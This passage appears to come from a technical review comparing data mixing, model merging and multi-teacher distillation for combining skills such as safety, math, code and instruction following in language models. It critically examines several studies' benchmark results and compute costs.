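Only SLERP beat the mixture on both measures, by 1.6 and 5.2 points. The other three merges were preferred more often than the mixture but reduced harm less. Aakanksha and colleagues report improvements of up to 8% in general performance and 10% in safety, but these came from different models. The 8% gain came from the linear merge, which was less safe than the mixture. The 10% gain came from merging models after preference training, with a method that lowered general performance by 7.4 points.

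The comparison also favors merging, because it includes four merging methods and several weights but only one baseline mixture. A mixture with 10% or 30% safety data might have offered a better balance.

Avoiding conflict can't fully explain the high general scores either, because three of the merges were preferred more often than the general specialist, which had no safety data to interfere with it. Averaging may also improve a model. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *MergeBench* that the developers of Llama 3 averaged models trained with different settings to make the result more robust. Merging two general specialists trained with different seeds would show how much of the gain comes from averaging alone.

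### Whether the winner changes with model size

Zhu, Pavuluri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-task Code LLMs*, conclude that mixing works better for small models and merging for larger ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, each at two sizes, on 268,000 programming problems and 417,000 examples of code summarization (describing code in words). They then compared one mixed run with four merging methods. The table gives the average percentage change from the specialists' scores over eight measures.

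| Model | Mixed data | Best merge | Worst merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −1.26 | −7.11 | −27.64 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | −1.89 | −2.75 | −13.78 |
| Qwen 7B | −2.57 | −2.08 | −4.51 |
| DeepSeek 7B | −0.17 | −0.01 | −3.63 |

Mixing the data clearly works better than merging for the small Qwen model. For the two 7B models, the best merge is ahead by only 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points, and Zhu and colleagues picked it from four candidates using the same test scores. The average merge lost more than the mixed model did, at 3.5% for Qwen 7B and 2.1% for DeepSeek 7B. The best merging method also depends on the model, since DELLA was the best for Qwen 7B and the worst for the other three models.

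The abstract also reports that a merged 7B model solved 92.7% of HumanEval, more than the specialist's 90.9%. In the paper's main table, however, the best merge scores 90.2%, the same as the mixed model.

The results do support the weaker claim that merging does less damage in larger models. Zhu and colleagues explain this by the correlation between the two specialists' weight changes, which was high in the small models and low at 7B. They take a high correlation as a sign that the tasks compete for the same weights. This explanation is doubtful, because a positive correlation means that the two tasks tend to change the weights in the same direction, and such changes don't cancel in a merge.

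Yifei He and colleagues found a similar effect of model size with skills closer to those of a general assistant. From each of several Llama and Gemma models, they trained five specialists, in instruction following, math, code, safety and multilingual understanding, and then merged them. To measure how much performance a merge preserved, they divided the merged model's score on each skill by the score of the specialist in that skill and averaged the results. The best merges kept about 80% of the specialists' performance with pretrained models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, and over 90% with models of 8 to 9 billion.

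These percentages overstate how well merging works, because the starting model already has some of each skill. If it scores 60 on a test and the specialist scores 80, a merged model that learned nothing would still keep 75% of the specialist's score. He and colleagues also trained models on all five skills together. These generally did better on the five skills than the merged models, though the gap was narrower for larger models. The merged models kept more of the starting model's ability in other areas, such as translation and reading comprehension.

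At the smallest model size tested, mixing did not clearly beat merging, and the better method depended on the skill. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B with the same training budget. An equal merge of math, code and instruction-following models averaged 34.1, and a model trained on an equal mixture of the data averaged 33.4. The merge scored 4.6 points higher on MATH-500 and 3.7 higher on MBPP+, a code test, while the mixture scored 6.0 points higher on IFEval, an instruction-following test.

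*Merge to Mix* (2025), which uses merged models to predict which datasets will work well together, reports that merged models sometimes outperformed models fine-tuned on the dataset mixture.

Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues (2025), in *DivMerge*, say that interference in merging grows with the number of tasks. Aakanksha and colleagues found some evidence of this when they merged models trained on different languages. General performance was about 6 points higher when they merged models for three languages than for six, although the three languages were also more closely related.

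### Letting the specialists see each other's data

Kim and colleagues argue that specialist models merge badly because separate training moves them into incompatible regions of weight space. They merged a math specialist and a code specialist, each trained from Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 examples. As the code specialist's weight increased, MATH-500 accuracy fell from about 85% to below 50%, and no weighting matched the math specialist at math and the code specialist at code. When they instead trained one model on 70% math and 30% code and the other on 30% math and 70% code, merges of the two did well on both the math and code tests over a wide range of weights.

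Their own results with three specialists are less discouraging. A TIES merge of the pure math, code and instruction-following specialists scored 83.1 on MATH-500, compared with 84.4 for the math specialist, and 68.1 on MBPP+, compared with 67.5 for the code specialist. These skills evidently fit into one set of weights, and pure specialists can sometimes be merged with almost no loss. The instruction-following specialist may have helped, since it scored 76.4 on MATH-500, while the code specialist scored only 53.9.

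Merging failed more seriously when Kim and colleagues combined a model that writes reasoning traces with one that answers directly. The merged model largely ignored the instruction to think or not to think, and its answers were long or short depending on which specialist was weighted more heavily. Again, training both models on partly mixed data largely solved the problem. Some skills depend on a contrast between two kinds of data, so a model can't learn them from either kind alone. Here, a pure specialist is trained on only one kind of instruction, so nothing in its training teaches it that the instruction should change its behavior.

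### The compute behind the comparisons

Morrison and colleagues report that adding safety took 517 training steps with merging and 12,311 with retraining. The retraining figure is the total for five runs with different amounts of safety data, while merging needed only one specialist. The merging figure leaves out the training of the general model. By the same count, one retraining run with all the safety data takes about 2,670 steps, as does training the general model and the safety specialist together.

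Merging therefore saves compute when a good general model already exists, or when a developer would otherwise have to repeat the whole run to find the right data proportions. For a model trained from scratch, He and colleagues estimated that training several specialists takes about as much compute as one mixed run. They also found that testing different merge settings could take longer than the merge.

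Extra compute can make merging look better than mixing if the mixed model was trained only once. Kim and colleagues propose a method that repeatedly trains specialists on partly mixed data, merges them and adjusts their data. Its single-round version uses about twice as much training compute as the basic specialists, and its multi-round version uses 0.70 to 0.75 times as much. These figures exclude the compute needed to test many candidate merges.

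None of these studies shows that joint training is a major source of conflict. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the mixed models came within 3% of the specialists on average, so merging had little loss to avoid. Where mixing did serious damage, as with Llama 2 on harmless prompts, merging also reduced the influence of the safety data, which could explain much of its advantage. The successful merges do show that a loss in a mixed run doesn't prove the skills are incompatible.

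### Distillation from several teachers

Distillation is a less restrictive test than merging, because the final weights don't have to be an average of the specialists' weights. Yang and colleagues used it in Nemotron-Cascade 2 under the name multi-domain on-policy distillation. The model being trained, called the student, writes its own answer to a prompt. A teacher chosen for that kind of prompt then computes how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. The training signal for token $y_t$ is

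$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt and the answer so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the signal is +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 0.05, the signal is −1.39, and training makes it less likely. Every token gets its own signal, whereas the reinforcement learning used elsewhere in the recipe gives one reward to the whole answer. The student also learns from the mistakes it actually makes, unlike in SFT, where it sees only someone else's answers.

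Nemotron-Cascade 2 had three teachers, all from the same training process:

- The math teacher was the model as it stood after SFT.
- The preference teacher came from reinforcement learning on human preferences, starting from the SFT model.
- The third teacher came from the reinforcement learning stages for instruction following, science questions, tool use and structured output.

Yang and colleagues wanted to repair losses that they attribute to reinforcement learning. Training with automatically checked rewards often shortened the model's reasoning and could hurt its math. Training on instruction following could make its answers less appealing to human judges, and training on human preferences could weaken its instruction following.

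Distillation recovered these losses quickly. In a math-only run, it raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, bringing the student back to its teacher's level. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 91.0 after 25 steps. On ArenaHard, a chat test, 52 steps of distillation raised the score on hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 and on creative writing from 40.6 to 71.0. Reinforcement learning on human preferences took 160 steps to reach 80.7 on hard prompts and 71.2 on creative writing. But this comparison leaves out the training of the preference teacher, which also came from reinforcement learning on human preferences.

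The math teacher came from a single mixed SFT run and was still good enough at math to teach the later model. Mixed SFT therefore can't have greatly harmed its math, but a smaller loss could have gone unnoticed because there was no math-only specialist to compare it with.

To test whether skills conflict in an SFT mixture, a developer could train a specialist on each skill's SFT data, distill the specialists into one student, and compare the student with an ordinary mixed model given the same total compute. If the student matched every specialist and the mixed model did not, this would show that one model can have all the skills and that the mixed model's shortfall came from ordinary mixed SFT. If the student did not match the specialists, the result would be less conclusive, because the student also trains on prompts from all the skills at once, so gradients from different skills can conflict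 during distillation too.
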